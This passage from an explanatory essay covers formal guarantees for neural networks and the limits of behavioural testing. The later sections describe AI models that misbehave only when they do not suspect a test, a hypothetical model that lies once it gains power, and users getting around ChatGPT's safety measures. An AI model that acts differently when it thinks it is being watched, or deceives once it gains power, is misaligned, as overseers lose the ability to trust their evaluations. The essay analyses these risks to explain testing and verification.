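For 49% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer that provably stays the same under changes of size 0.5. A change of that size could alter one colour value by half its range, or every value in a typical image by about a third of one brightness step. The method estimates p from a sample of votes, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Each guarantee also covers only images close to one that somebody has already chosen.

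In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and proved a minimum accuracy for them over all possible inputs. One way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to try all 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, inputs. They found shorter proofs by working out how the networks chose the largest number. As with Boolos's inference, these proofs depended on understanding why the result was true. But the shortest proofs usually guaranteed less accuracy, because small irregularities in the networks added up.

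Wilson Wu and colleagues later did this for networks that had learned to combine the 120 members of a group. Their check ran about three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These tasks have an obvious right answer and few enough inputs to try them all. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved a comparable guarantee for a language model in ordinary use. AI agents can now write very long proofs, but that doesn't help much without a precise statement to prove or a good explanation of how the network works.

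### Testing, and models that suspect a test

Developers therefore still rely mostly on tests to judge how language models will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Attackers keep looking for inputs the testers missed.

Successful tests can prove less than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing that test. Ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure, and the result would apply only to similar roads and drivers.

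An essay in Scientific American makes a more basic objection. One model might always tell the truth, while another tells the truth until it gains power at a certain time and then lies. The two behave identically before that time, so no earlier test of their behaviour can distinguish them. This is correct, but no number of past sunrises can logically guarantee another either. People have good reasons to expect the sun to rise, but much weaker ones to expect a model to behave the same way in new circumstances, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it.

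AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result, but if it did, the tests could miss a lot.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects none of the tests, 1,000 of them should expose about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 23,000. If it suspects 96% of them, only the other 40 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none rises to 67%. Testers would have to run 25,000 tests to get 1,000 that the model doesn't suspect.

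Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognize by basing it on real tasks, or they can monitor the model in ordinary use. They can also read its written reasoning for signs that it is treating a task as a test, though the reasoning can omit this. A proof about a program that limits a model's actions, such as the program between the network and the robot's motors, holds whether or not the model treats a task as a test.
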